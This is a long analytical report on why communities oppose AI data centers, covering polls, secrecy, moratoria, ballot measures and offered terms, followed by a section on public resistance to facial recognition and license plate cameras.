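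A typical large data center in Virginia, about 250,000 square feet, employs around 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, according to the state's auditors. Construction can employ up to 1,500 people at its peak. This difference explains why about a hundred building tradesmen rallied for a data center in Westfield, Massachusetts, outnumbering the dozen or so residents who came to oppose it (photograph in Paleologopoulos, 2026, *As Westfield data center permit vote looms, UMass poll shows souring national opinions*). Tax revenue is a better argument for the industry. *Take This Data Center and Shove It* (The American Prospect, 2026) is hostile to the industry but concedes that the counties of northern Virginia made very good use of decades of tech tax revenue, even while they offered the companies subsidies.

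### Secrecy

PG&E's manager hid his name from the people he was arguing with. In data center disputes, the company is commonly anonymous, and the officials who know its name have often signed nondisclosure agreements. Developers want secrecy because landowners raise their prices when they learn that a rich company is buying, and because competitors would like to know where the company plans to expand.

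Project Blue, a data center complex proposed near Tucson, Arizona, shows how secrecy can go wrong. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, would not name its customer, and county officials had signed a confidentiality agreement. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the developer 290 acres. In July a local news site, Arizona Luminaria, identified the customer as Amazon from a 2023 county memo, so some officials had known the name for about two years before the public did. The project also needed Tucson to annex the land and supply water. Residents packed the public meetings, and in August the city council refused unanimously.

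The secrecy made it hard to judge the developer's promises. Beale said the project would replace all the water it used, but residents who did not know who would run the data center could not look up that company's record elsewhere. Tucson is in a desert, so the plan might have failed even if Amazon had announced it on the first day.

Sometimes officials also keep the measurements secret. When *The Oregonian* asked for Google's water figures, the city of The Dalles sued to keep them confidential as a trade secret, and released them only after a legal fight of more than a year. The city may have had a good case for supplying the water, but residents could not assess it without the figures.

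Koyama and colleagues recommend publishing incentive agreements before the final vote and limiting confidentiality where a deal affects local resources or taxes. They note that the companies' recent promises cover water and power but not the approval process, although a third of the opposing posts were about siting and secrecy. Voters may also care about the process, since TrueDot found that 28% said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited data centers.

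### The building, the companies or AI itself

A resident may object to a data center's noise, to the companies behind it, or to artificial intelligence. Quieter fans would address only the noise, and no change to the site would satisfy someone who opposes data centers in order to slow AI down.

Several findings suggest that residents object mainly to the data center itself rather than to AI. Annenberg found that opposition to data centers rose by 12 points between March and July, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be chance. People who had not used AI in the past month were much more likely than frequent users to expect it to harm the country (54% versus 29%), but only slightly more likely to oppose a local data center (64% versus 60%). If dislike of AI were the main cause, frequent users should have been much less opposed. Opponents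 surveyed by Gallup mostly cited resources, pollution, quality of life and money, and concerns about AI made up most of the small remainder.

Other findings suggest that views of AI contribute to the opposition. In the ITIF survey, 42% of respondents favored building more data centers in the United States for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% were against. For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against. The buildings would look much the same, so the difference presumably reflects what people think of AI. However, the question was about the whole country, where noise and water use would mostly affect other people. Gallup also found that 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, compared with 71% for a data center, a gap that fear of physical danger is unlikely to explain.

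The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomized experiment. In its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but judge a data center by their opinion of the AI industry. The institute's main survey, published in its *Data Center Opinion Project*, asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence". If the experiment used the same phrase, the wording may have led people to answer that way.

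The Salata Institute concluded the opposite, that people judge data centers much like other big industrial projects. On its scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57). But YouGov collected those answers in November 2025, before most of the backlash. By August 2026, data centers had the least support of the ten kinds of development in the ITIF survey, well behind power plants. Both institutes could be right, since opinion may have changed between the surveys.

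The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* found that opposition dropped from 57% to 38% when a proposal came with AI safety rules. The institute campaigns for such rules, and the result is weaker evidence of why residents object than it seems, because people tend to like a project better when it comes with any safeguard. A promise of lower bills might have had the same effect.

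Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition but doesn't account for most of it. It may be why data centers are less popular than warehouses, which also bring traffic and take up land. It can't easily explain the rise in opposition in the spring of 2026, unless people who already disliked AI had only just begun to connect it with data centers. Comparing how much opposition rose among people who fear AI and among people who don't would test that.

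Distrust of the companies is harder to separate from other motives because it affects how people hear everything else. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* describes a rally in Philadelphia in August where a protester named Sharmin Hossain objected to data centers' effect on the climate, their water use, the cost of electricity and their part in surveillance through license plate readers. She called the companies behind them "unaccountable". A survey that allowed only one answer would have recorded just one of her objections. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, complain that protests against AI often have no clear target, and cite posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water use of chatbots. Hossain's objections are more coherent, since they all concern companies she considers unaccountable.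 To measure this distrust properly, a pollster would have to describe the same building with the same power and water use, and change only who owned it and what the computers did.

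## When does local opposition stop a data center, and when do better terms win approval?

Neighbors who want to stop a planned data center need a council, a utility or a majority of voters to refuse it. Refusal is easiest while the developer still needs their approval or services. Tucson could stop Project Blue because the project needed the city to annex its land and supply its water. Once a developer holds its permits, opponents can often do little more than argue about the conditions.

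### Do early restrictions prevent construction?

In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, Miklian (2026) compiled 2,191 data center projects from four public sources and matched them by county with 603 local moratoria and other restrictions. Local governments in 445 counties adopted these restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026, and 534 of the restrictions date from 2026.

Most of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions did so before any project was recorded there. No project was ever recorded in 256 of them, and nine got one only after adopting their first restriction. Another 147 already had a project, and the order of events is unclear in the other 33. Boise, Idaho, also approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the November election although nobody had applied to build one, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm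 backlash* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached neighboring towns, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* by Data Center Watch (2026), which tracks the industry's political risks. Counties with a project were still more likely to adopt a restriction. About 27% of them did, compared with 10% of counties without one.

Local governments tended to adopt restrictions soon after a project was announced or not at all. Miklian followed 274 counties from their first recorded announcement. Of these, 33 adopted their first restriction in the announcement month or the five months after it, nine in the next six months, and 12 in the second year. These counts exaggerate the early peak a little, because counties with a 2026 announcement have not had a second year yet. The monthly rates account for this and show the same pattern. In an average month, about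 one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction. The rate was 1.76 percentage points higher in the first six months after an announcement and less than half a point higher after that.

It is harder to tell whether these restrictions stop projects. Miklian had announcement dates for 898 projects, 110 of them in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, developers had started building 18 of the 110 (16%) and 370 of the other 788 (47%). Most of this gap comes from timing, since developers had announced 86 of the 110 in 2026 and so had ten months at most to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more, so the data are compatible with restrictions having no effect on construction.

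Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects in counties with restrictions (22%), against 71 of the other 788 (9%). But the restriction clearly came first in only eight of the 24 cases. The cancellation came first in ten, and both fell in the same month in six. A developer who was already losing interest, or could not get a grid connection, might have cancelled whatever the county did.

Miklian also expected early restrictions to work best where residents had organized before the vote, but found the reverse. Among projects under early restrictions, developers had started 17 of the 71 in counties with an earlier protest or other recorded action, but only one of the 39 in counties without. After adjustment, the projects in counties without recorded opposition were about 20 points less likely to have started than projects under no early restriction, while those in counties with opposition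 were only about one point less likely. Miklian suggests that residents often organize when a company files for a permit, and by then a moratorium on new applications may come too late to cover the project. Protest would then be a sign that the project was already well advanced, rather than a cause of its progress.

Even this contrast depends on knowing where opposition existed, and the records are poor. When language models checked the source excerpts for 100 entries in one of the trackers Miklian used, only seven fully supported the entry's claim about which group was involved, and another ten partly supported it. Miklian also matches by county, counting every project in a county as facing a city's moratorium that applies only inside the city. The 110 projects include one by the company Nebius that Independence, Missouri, expressly exempted from its moratorium. Leaving it out changes the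 estimate only slightly, to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero.

In the abstract, Miklian claims more than these results support. Miklian links success to restricting a project in its first six months, but the timing analysis measured when counties adopted restrictions, not whether the restrictions worked. Miklian also describes a strong spillover between neighboring counties. The estimate for neighbors that shared an opposition group was large, at 5.8 points a month, but it is based on five adoptions and its interval also includes zero. Finally, Miklian suggests that local news coverage leads to more successful resistance. Residents were more likely to have taken some recorded action where journalists had covered the project (22 of 95 counties, against 9 of 96), but counties with and without coverage then adopted restrictions at almost the same rate (11 of 82 and 10 of 82).

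The study shows convincingly that restrictions multiplied in 2026 and that most of them came before any project. The construction figures may never include a county that acts this early, because developers who read its rules can apply somewhere else. If that happens often, the comparison of 898 announced projects misses the main effect of local restrictions. Tracking where those developers apply instead would show how often it happens.

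### The ballot results

The ballot results were much more one-sided than the construction data. Miklian identified 42 questions specifically about data centers on ballots on November 3, 2026, in 39 places across eight states. The side against data centers won all 42, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%. Restrictions won 79.7% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, and 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%.

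*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a tally for the election website Ballotpedia, instead lists 41 measures on the same day, 40 of which went against data centers. The two lists compare as follows.

| Type of question, November 3 | Miklian | Bonatesta |
|---|---|---|
| Binding restriction or condition, approved | 26 | 25 |
| Advisory question against development, approved | 3 | 2 |
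| Binding permission or deal, rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory question in favor, rejected | 7 | 7 |
| Review rule for all large projects in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected | Not counted | 1 |
| Total | 42 | 41 |

The main difference is Harwood, whose measure covered large industrial projects in general and so does not meet Miklian's definition. The lists must also differ in a few other places, since Bonatesta's measures come from ten states. Voters had also decided six measures earlier in the year, all against data centers. Adding them to Bonatesta's 40 of 41 gives 46 of 47 for the year, not for election day alone. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* gives the same figure as of November 13.

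Miklian's abstract describes the 42 results as rejections of data center proposals, but only 13 of the questions asked voters to permit or endorse development. In the other 29, opponents proposed a ban, pause or condition, and voters approved it. Some of the conditions would still allow a data center. For example, Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

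These places are also not a random sample of American towns. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) counts 21 of the 41 measures in Ohio alone. Whalen's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) reports that a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped local leaders draft many of them. Elsewhere, some opponents never got a measure onto the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a judge in Independence ruled that the city's tax incentives for the Nebius project could not be put to a referendum. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk threw out about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected 2,800 signatures but needed about 5,000. The polls in the previous section suggest that data centers would have lost many of these votes too, but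 probably not by a median of 77% to 23%.

Harwood's vote is a poor guide to what its residents think of data centers, because someone could vote against the proposed rule without wanting another data center. The measure would have required an independent technical review, more public information and at least one hearing before the city approved a large project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) points out that it would not have affected the data center Applied Digital was already building there. The mayor argued that the rule would also burden other businesses and would be too expensive for so small a city. The measure's supporters blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

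### Why a moratorium often spares the project that provoked it

Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers for 180 days in March 2026, after residents and environmental groups pressed the council to act. The pause covers facilities of 20 megawatts or more whose developers applied after March 3. Two projects already in permitting remain under the old rules, so the pause doesn't stop them.

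Councils have legal reasons to do this. American law generally protects a developer who has obtained a permit and spent money relying on it, and some states protect an application from the day the company files it. Lawyers call these protections vested rights. A council that ignores them risks a lawsuit against a much richer opponent. Developers have sued Saline Township, Michigan, and Chatham County, North Carolina, to overturn zoning decisions, according to *Harvard scholar* (Mural, 2026).

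Moratoria often exempt projects already under review for political reasons as well. Most local moratoria are pauses that give officials time to write standards, as Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you*, so they are aimed at future applications. Exempting the project under review also preserves the jobs and tax revenue that officials have already promised. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to document their timelines, utility arrangements and approvals carefully, because legislators often write exemptions for projects already in process.

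An exemption creates a cutoff date, and if officials discuss it for weeks, developers have time to file before it. A council can avoid this by passing an emergency ordinance that takes effect at once, but emergency measures usually need more votes. Pulaski County, Arkansas, fell short in this way. The county announced that its one-year moratorium had passed with exactly the ten votes it needed, then found that only eight members had voted for it (Broadband Breakfast, *Arkansas County's Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount*, 2026).

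Some local measures affect projects that are already well advanced. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centers by 86% to 14%, and it covered at least one project that was nearly ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In November, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected the council's rezoning of four parcels of rural land. In April, the water authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted new water and sewer service to data centers for a year, including one that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory were already developing. In each case, local people could withhold something the developer still needed, whether permission to build, a zoning change or water.

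### State halts and state preemption

States can stop data centers statewide or take the decision away from counties. In the summer of 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt on new hyperscale data centers, the first such moratorium by a state. She cited the centers' use of energy and water, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

Maine would have been the first state with a data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, after the legislature passed it in the spring. Mills said she would have signed it if it had exempted an approved $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town with few other prospects that she said "needs those jobs." She instead signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives, and announced a council to study them.

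In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a state usually friendly to the industry, ordered a pause on grid connections and an audit of data center projects. Such a pause can delay even a developer who has every local permit, unless the developer builds a power plant on the site. A week after Abbott's order, the city council of Jefferson, in east Texas, unanimously passed a resolution against data center development.

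Other states protect developers from local governments. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that forbids counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way." Its legislators cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. Others allow some local limits but have set deadlines for local decisions or narrowed the grounds on which a town can refuse a permit. The threat of preemption can be enough to stop a local limit. In Hood County, Texas, officials dropped a proposed six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it, Mural reports.

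States have their own reasons to want the power to decide. Thirty-eight of them offer tax incentives for data centers, and a county's refusal can spoil a deal that the state has worked to attract. States can also argue that counties consider noise and traffic but ignore the benefits to the rest of the state. Opponents answer that the state overlooks the noise because it is weighing only the revenue. The smart meter cases suggest what preemption can and cannot achieve. It got meters installed in France despite hundreds of local bans, but it did nothing to reconcile the people in California who had asked for bans. A data center is also more visible than a meter, and voters can punish the local officials who approve one. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members who had supported a data center.

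The federal government wants faster construction. Its framework for AI policy asks Congress to preempt state laws on AI, but a December 2025 executive order says the proposed preemption should leave state data center laws alone. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that the same order also tells agencies to identify money they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and that this part does not exempt data center rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have instead proposed a national pause on construction, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes their bill as unlikely to advance.

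### How much investment has opposition blocked?

The most commonly cited figure for data center development that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025 is $156 billion. Headlines in September 2026 gave a more recent total of $68 billion, with the projects described as "disrupted" in one and "on hold" in another.

Such totals help show that opposition has become expensive, but they are a poor measure of how much building it has prevented. They count a delayed project the same as a cancelled one, although the company may finish it a year late. Miklian's cancellation dates show how hard it is to establish that opposition was the cause. A project's value also depends on which figure is used. In Clarksville, Arkansas, Serverfarm is building a data center that local reports price at $6.6 billion, while the city has authorized up to $55 billion in bonds for it. A tracker that used the bond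 figure would value the project at more than eight times its reported price.

### Do better terms change votes?

Developers and officials often hope that offering better terms will win approval when explaining the project better has not. Surveys offer some support for this. For example, the AI Policy Institute found that opposition dropped when a proposal came with AI safety rules. But residents at a hearing have to decide whether the company will keep to such conditions, which people answering a poll can take for granted.

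On November 3, voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a summary of terms that their village council had passed to guide its negotiations with EdgeConneX, a data center company. This was the closest that voters came to judging a set of terms in an election. The result is evidence that negotiated terms don't guarantee approval, but it can't show that terms make no difference, because residents who wanted a tougher deal and residents who wanted no data center would both have voted no.

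#### Special tariffs for large users

A large-user tariff is a separate set of electricity rates and contract rules for customers above a certain size. It is meant to keep the utility from charging households for equipment it builds to serve a data center. A bill passed by the New Jersey Assembly would make data centers that use more than 100 megawatts pay at least 85% of the cost of serving them for ten years.

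Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and a substation for one data center and plans to recover $20 million a year for ten years, ignoring interest. The data center closes after three years, when $140 million is still outstanding. If the utility has 500,000 other customers, each owes $280. If a rule requires the company to pay at least 85% of the cost over the full ten years, even if it closes early, it has to pay $170 million in total, and the other customers owe at most $60 each. The rule offers little protection if the company goes bankrupt, so utilities may also ask for a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company.

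A tariff doesn't address the price of generating capacity, which a data center's extra demand pushes up in PJM's auctions even if the data center pays for all of its own lines and substations. A company can therefore truthfully promise to pay its full share while its neighbors' bills go up.

There is little evidence that tariffs win votes. Utility commissions set electricity rates, and none of the measures in Bonatesta's breakdown offered voters a tariff. The Salata Institute found that expected quality of life mattered much more to people's support than electricity prices, although Davis Wright Tremaine calls ratepayer protection the dominant political issue in data center regulation. Tariffs may do more to satisfy regulators than neighbors. Critics also object when a company presents a tariff as a concession to the community. They consider paying for the equipment it uses an ordinary obligation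 and see no reason for residents to drop their objections in return.

#### Payments to the community

In a community benefit agreement, a developer signs a contract to provide things such as money for schools, a fire engine or jobs for local people. Community groups or the local government often promise their support in return. In a payment in lieu of taxes, the city typically takes ownership of the property, which removes it from the tax rolls, and leases it back to the company. The company then pays an agreed sum instead of the tax. This sum is usually smaller than the tax would have been, so it is partly a discount for the company, even if officials describe it as a benefit to the town.

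Clarksville's voters approved such an arrangement on December 1, according to Platt's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The city council had passed two ordinances in July that authorized the bonds, the leases and an agreement on payments in lieu of taxes, and opponents collected 425 signatures against each to force a referendum. If Ballotpedia counts both results as favoring data centers, its total for the year becomes 46 of 49. Later in December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban.

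Clarksville is the best evidence that money can win a vote, but it is weak evidence. McCauley notes that the measures dealt with financing, not directly with whether to build the data center. Construction had already been under way for most of the year. Platt's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026) describes one resident, Karen Fawley, who had heard about the plan in passing two years earlier, then watched through her mother's hospital window in January as workers cleared a wooded hillside. A voter who disliked the project might reasonably have thought that the hillside was gone anyway and the town might as well have the payments.

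This is close to what critics mean by buying consent. They object that the offer comes after officials have made the real decision, or that the town is too poor to refuse it. Jay, the former mill town in Maine, might have accepted terms that a wealthy suburb would reject. Critics also object that the money doesn't always go to the people who bear the burden. If a company pays $2 million a year to a town of 5,000 households, each household gains $400 in services. The 50 households that can hear the cooling fans gain no more than a family three miles away, and the other households can outvote them.

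Defenders of these payments reasonably reply that people who live beside something that benefits others deserve compensation, and that building the data center and paying them nothing would hardly be fairer. A payment looks most like compensation if it goes mainly to the nearest neighbors, if residents see the contract before the vote, and if refusing is a realistic choice. It looks most like a bribe if officials negotiate it in private with a company whose name they have promised not to reveal.

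#### Disclosure rules

Disclosure rules require developers or officials to publish the main facts before a decision, such as the customer's name, the expected water and power use, and any tax incentives. Some states now also restrict the nondisclosure agreements that local officials sign. These rules address situations like the one in Harwood. The mayors of Harwood and neighboring Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025, and residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September, according to the campaigner Michael Swartz in Rogelberg (2026), *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*. Applied Digital says it holds town halls and meetings well beyond what the law requires.

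Disclosure doesn't seem to make people more favorable to data centers. In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, executives from the developer Cloverleaf answered residents' questions at a meeting in May. In November the village voted 1,033 to 151 against a question about large-scale data center development (NBC 26, *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*). Residents of Waterloo, Iowa, pressed their council for a pause after they learned that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. A developer who looked only at cases like these would conclude that secrecy works better than disclosure.

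The better argument for disclosure is that it makes the result easier to accept, whichever side wins. If the terms were in the newspaper a month before the vote, nobody can fairly say that the company bought the town's consent in secret. Critics still complain when a company publishes the terms only after the council has committed, because residents can no longer influence the decision.

#### Company pledges

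Pledges are the easiest of these measures because a company can make one without negotiating. Microsoft has made one about household bills, and Google has made one about water use. Rogelberg reports that after the November elections, companies including OpenAI hurried to rebrand their data centers and advertise perks for the towns that accept them.

The early pledges did not prevent the backlash. Local opposition kept rising in Annenberg's surveys, and voters then rejected data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them. Opposition might have risen even faster without the pledges, but they weren't enough to win over a majority.

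A developer may also drop a pledge when its strategy or the market changes, or sell the site to a company that never promised anything. Critics object that the town gives its permission up front and has no remedy if the company doesn't deliver. Officials can make the promise enforceable by writing it into a permit or a contract with penalties.

Some voters have demanded that. In November, Perry, Ohio, passed a measure that requires developers of hyperscale data centers to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives, and Grove City's measure includes enforceable standards for a project's effects on the community. But some people who voted for these measures may hope that no developer ever meets the conditions. Future votes in Grove City and Janesville, Wisconsin, should eventually show how many people oppose even a data center that does, because the next developer to apply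 in either city will have to put a specific project and its terms to a public vote. Janesville's rule covers any project worth more than $450 million on a former General Motors site.

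## Why do communities turn against facial recognition and license plate cameras?

Some communities have banned or voted down police cameras, as others have done with data centers. Opponents object to facial recognition because it can pick out the wrong person, and some systems do so more often when the person is Black or Asian. License plate readers usually get the plate right, so the argument is mainly about who can search the records afterwards.

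### How software matches a face

British police use live, retrospective and operator-initiated facial recognition (Science & Technology in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). A live system checks passers-by against a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer uses an existing picture of a suspect, such as a still from a shop's security camera, to look for similar faces in a police database. In an operator-initiated search, an officer photographs somebody in the street and searches on the spot.

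Facial recognition software turns each face into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to produce similar lists for two photos of the same person. The software compares the list for a new photo with the lists for photos on file and gives each pair a match score, often between 0 and 1. The threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. Police who set it low catch more wanted people but also get more false alarms.

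Testers measure the two kinds of error separately, as Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* explains. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system identifies. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly flags.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the system identifies 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. About 92% of the alerts are wrong, even though the system flags only one in a thousand people who aren't on the list. If police raise the threshold so that the system wrongly flags only 0.001% of people and identifies 80% of those on the list, they get eight correct alerts and about one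 false one. With one listed person in the crowd instead of ten, the stricter setting would produce about as many false alerts as correct ones.

London's figures now look more like those for the stricter setting. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, or at most one in 250,000. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the force scanned about 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests in 2025.

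The British Transport Police had a very different result at some of London's busiest stations, where they scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, called the figures laughable, but the rate of false alerts was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's. Either nobody on the watchlist walked past or the software missed them. We can't tell which from real deployments, because nobody knows how many wanted people were in the crowd.

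### Wrongful arrests

Even a rare false alert can be serious for the person it picks out. Police stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station in February 2024 because a live facial recognition system had wrongly matched him with a wanted man. Vickers reports in *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition* that officers let him go after about 30 minutes, once he had shown them a photo of his passport.

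In the United States, police have wrongly jailed people after running recorded images through facial recognition software. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after the software linked a poor security video image to his driver's license photo, and held him for about 30 hours. By April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests after police relied on facial recognition, according to *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, the website of Ban the Scan, a coalition that wants to ban the technology.

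Police say a match is only a lead and a person always checks it. In Williams's case the check was a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him out after watching the video. That added little evidence, because the software had already chosen Williams for looking like the man in the video. A useful check would use evidence that doesn't depend on his face, such as where his phone was that day.

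### Unequal error rates

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the NeoFace software that the Metropolitan Police uses for live scanning. ID Tech Wire reported that the test found no false positives at a threshold of 0.64. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that false positives increased at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that significantly more of them involved Black people.

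NPL's worst result, published in December 2025, was for the software that searches the Police National Database. The false positive rates in the table come from Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, and a news report in the AI Incident Database adds that they apply to a lower setting of the software. At those rates, in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, the police would expect fewer than one wrong result if those people were white and 55 if they were Black.

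| Software | Police use | Setting | Differences between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoFace (2023) | Live | 0.60 and above | Not statistically significant |
| NeoFace (2023) | Live | 0.58 and 0.56 | Significantly more false positives for Black people |
| Cognitec (2025) | Retrospective | Lower setting | False positives: white 0.04%, Asian 4.0%, Black 5.5% |
| Corsight Apollo 4 (2026) | Live | 55 and 63 (out of 100) | Not statistically significant |

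The police had known about the problem and preferred the lower setting. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The ICO, the data protection regulator, had met regularly with the Home Office, which oversees policing, but learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Two elected police commissioners, speaking for their national association, the APCC, said that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Home Office has bought a replacement that forces can adopt from 2027, and says it showed no significant bias in testing.

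The newer results suggest that police can largely avoid unequal errors by choosing good software and a high threshold. But police can change the threshold, and people walking past the cameras can't see how it is set.

There is also some reason to doubt that the problem has gone away in London. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2025 annual report involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 5% of the time if half the people scanned were Black, and less than 0.2% of the time if 30% were. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black, and the share is higher in some of the places where police use the cameras, but it would have to be close to half for chance to be a good explanation.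 Even if the software is not at fault, a watchlist containing many Black people would give Black passers-by more chances to resemble someone on it.

### License plate readers: a record of where the car went

A license plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software converts the plate into text and stores it with the time, the place and a description of the vehicle. The system can also alert officers when a stolen car passes.

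A driver who passes four cameras on the way to work and four on the way home leaves about 170 records in a month of working days. Each record shows little, but together they can show which clinic or church the driver visits and whose house the car is parked near at night. Plate records can therefore reveal more about people's movements than smart meter data, which show when people are out.

License plate cameras can also lead to police mistakes. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered a woman and four girls out of their car at gunpoint after a plate reader matched their plate number to that of a motorcycle stolen in another state. The software had read the plate correctly, and the officers could have seen that the vehicle was not a motorcycle.

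But the main objection is to data sharing. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, lets police departments search one another's cameras. *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026) describes a database that law enforcement can access nationwide. In 2025 journalists found that local officers in several states had run searches for federal immigration agents. That August an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had let the federal border agency search the state's plate data, although Illinois law forbids sharing that data for immigration enforcement. A town's cameras can therefore help immigration agents even if the town refuses to.

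In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country for a woman and said the reason was that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Even if that is true, most communities that own those cameras had no say in the search, and some are in states that protect abortion.

Officers have also used the records for private purposes. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend and her new partner more than 200 times. Percival reports that several Texas departments have arrested officers or opened investigations over alleged misuse. These cases came to light because the system logs who searches and why, but officers can enter false reasons, and the logs help only if someone reviews them.

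### How San Diego's streetlights became police cameras

San Diego's streetlights are an example of function creep. In 2016 the city council approved more than 3,000 new streetlights with sensors, which were supposed to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. The streetlights also had cameras, and police began to use the video in 2018. Most residents and council members found out only later. After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020.

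The council then adopted a surveillance oversight ordinance. Such laws require a city agency to explain what a surveillance tool does, publish rules for its use and get the council's approval before buying or using it. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first one in 2016, and many later ones also require annual reports.

In 2023, San Diego police asked for about 500 streetlight cameras with Flock's plate readers. The citizens' privacy board set up under the city's ordinance voted against the plan, but the council approved it. In 2026 the council voted to end the Flock contract and turn the plate readers off. *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026) links to that vote.

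The ordinance made the council debate the cameras in public before the police had them, which had not happened with the first streetlights. It did not prevent the purchase, but residents who disliked the result in 2023 knew which officials had voted for it.

### Bans, cancellations and ballot votes

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, as part of an oversight ordinance. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June. Perera (2019) reported that on the day of Somerville's vote, the largest maker of police body cameras announced it wouldn't add the technology to its products. Boston, Portland and Minneapolis also passed bans.

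Some governments later loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 let the police use it again to investigate violent crimes. Virginia stopped local police from using it in 2021 but a year later allowed software that passes an accuracy test. San Francisco kept its ban on facial recognition, but in 2024 voters let the police try other surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy. Worry about crime was a large part of the argument for all three changes.

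A ban also needs enforcement. In 2025, reporters found that New Orleans police had been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules did not allow this.

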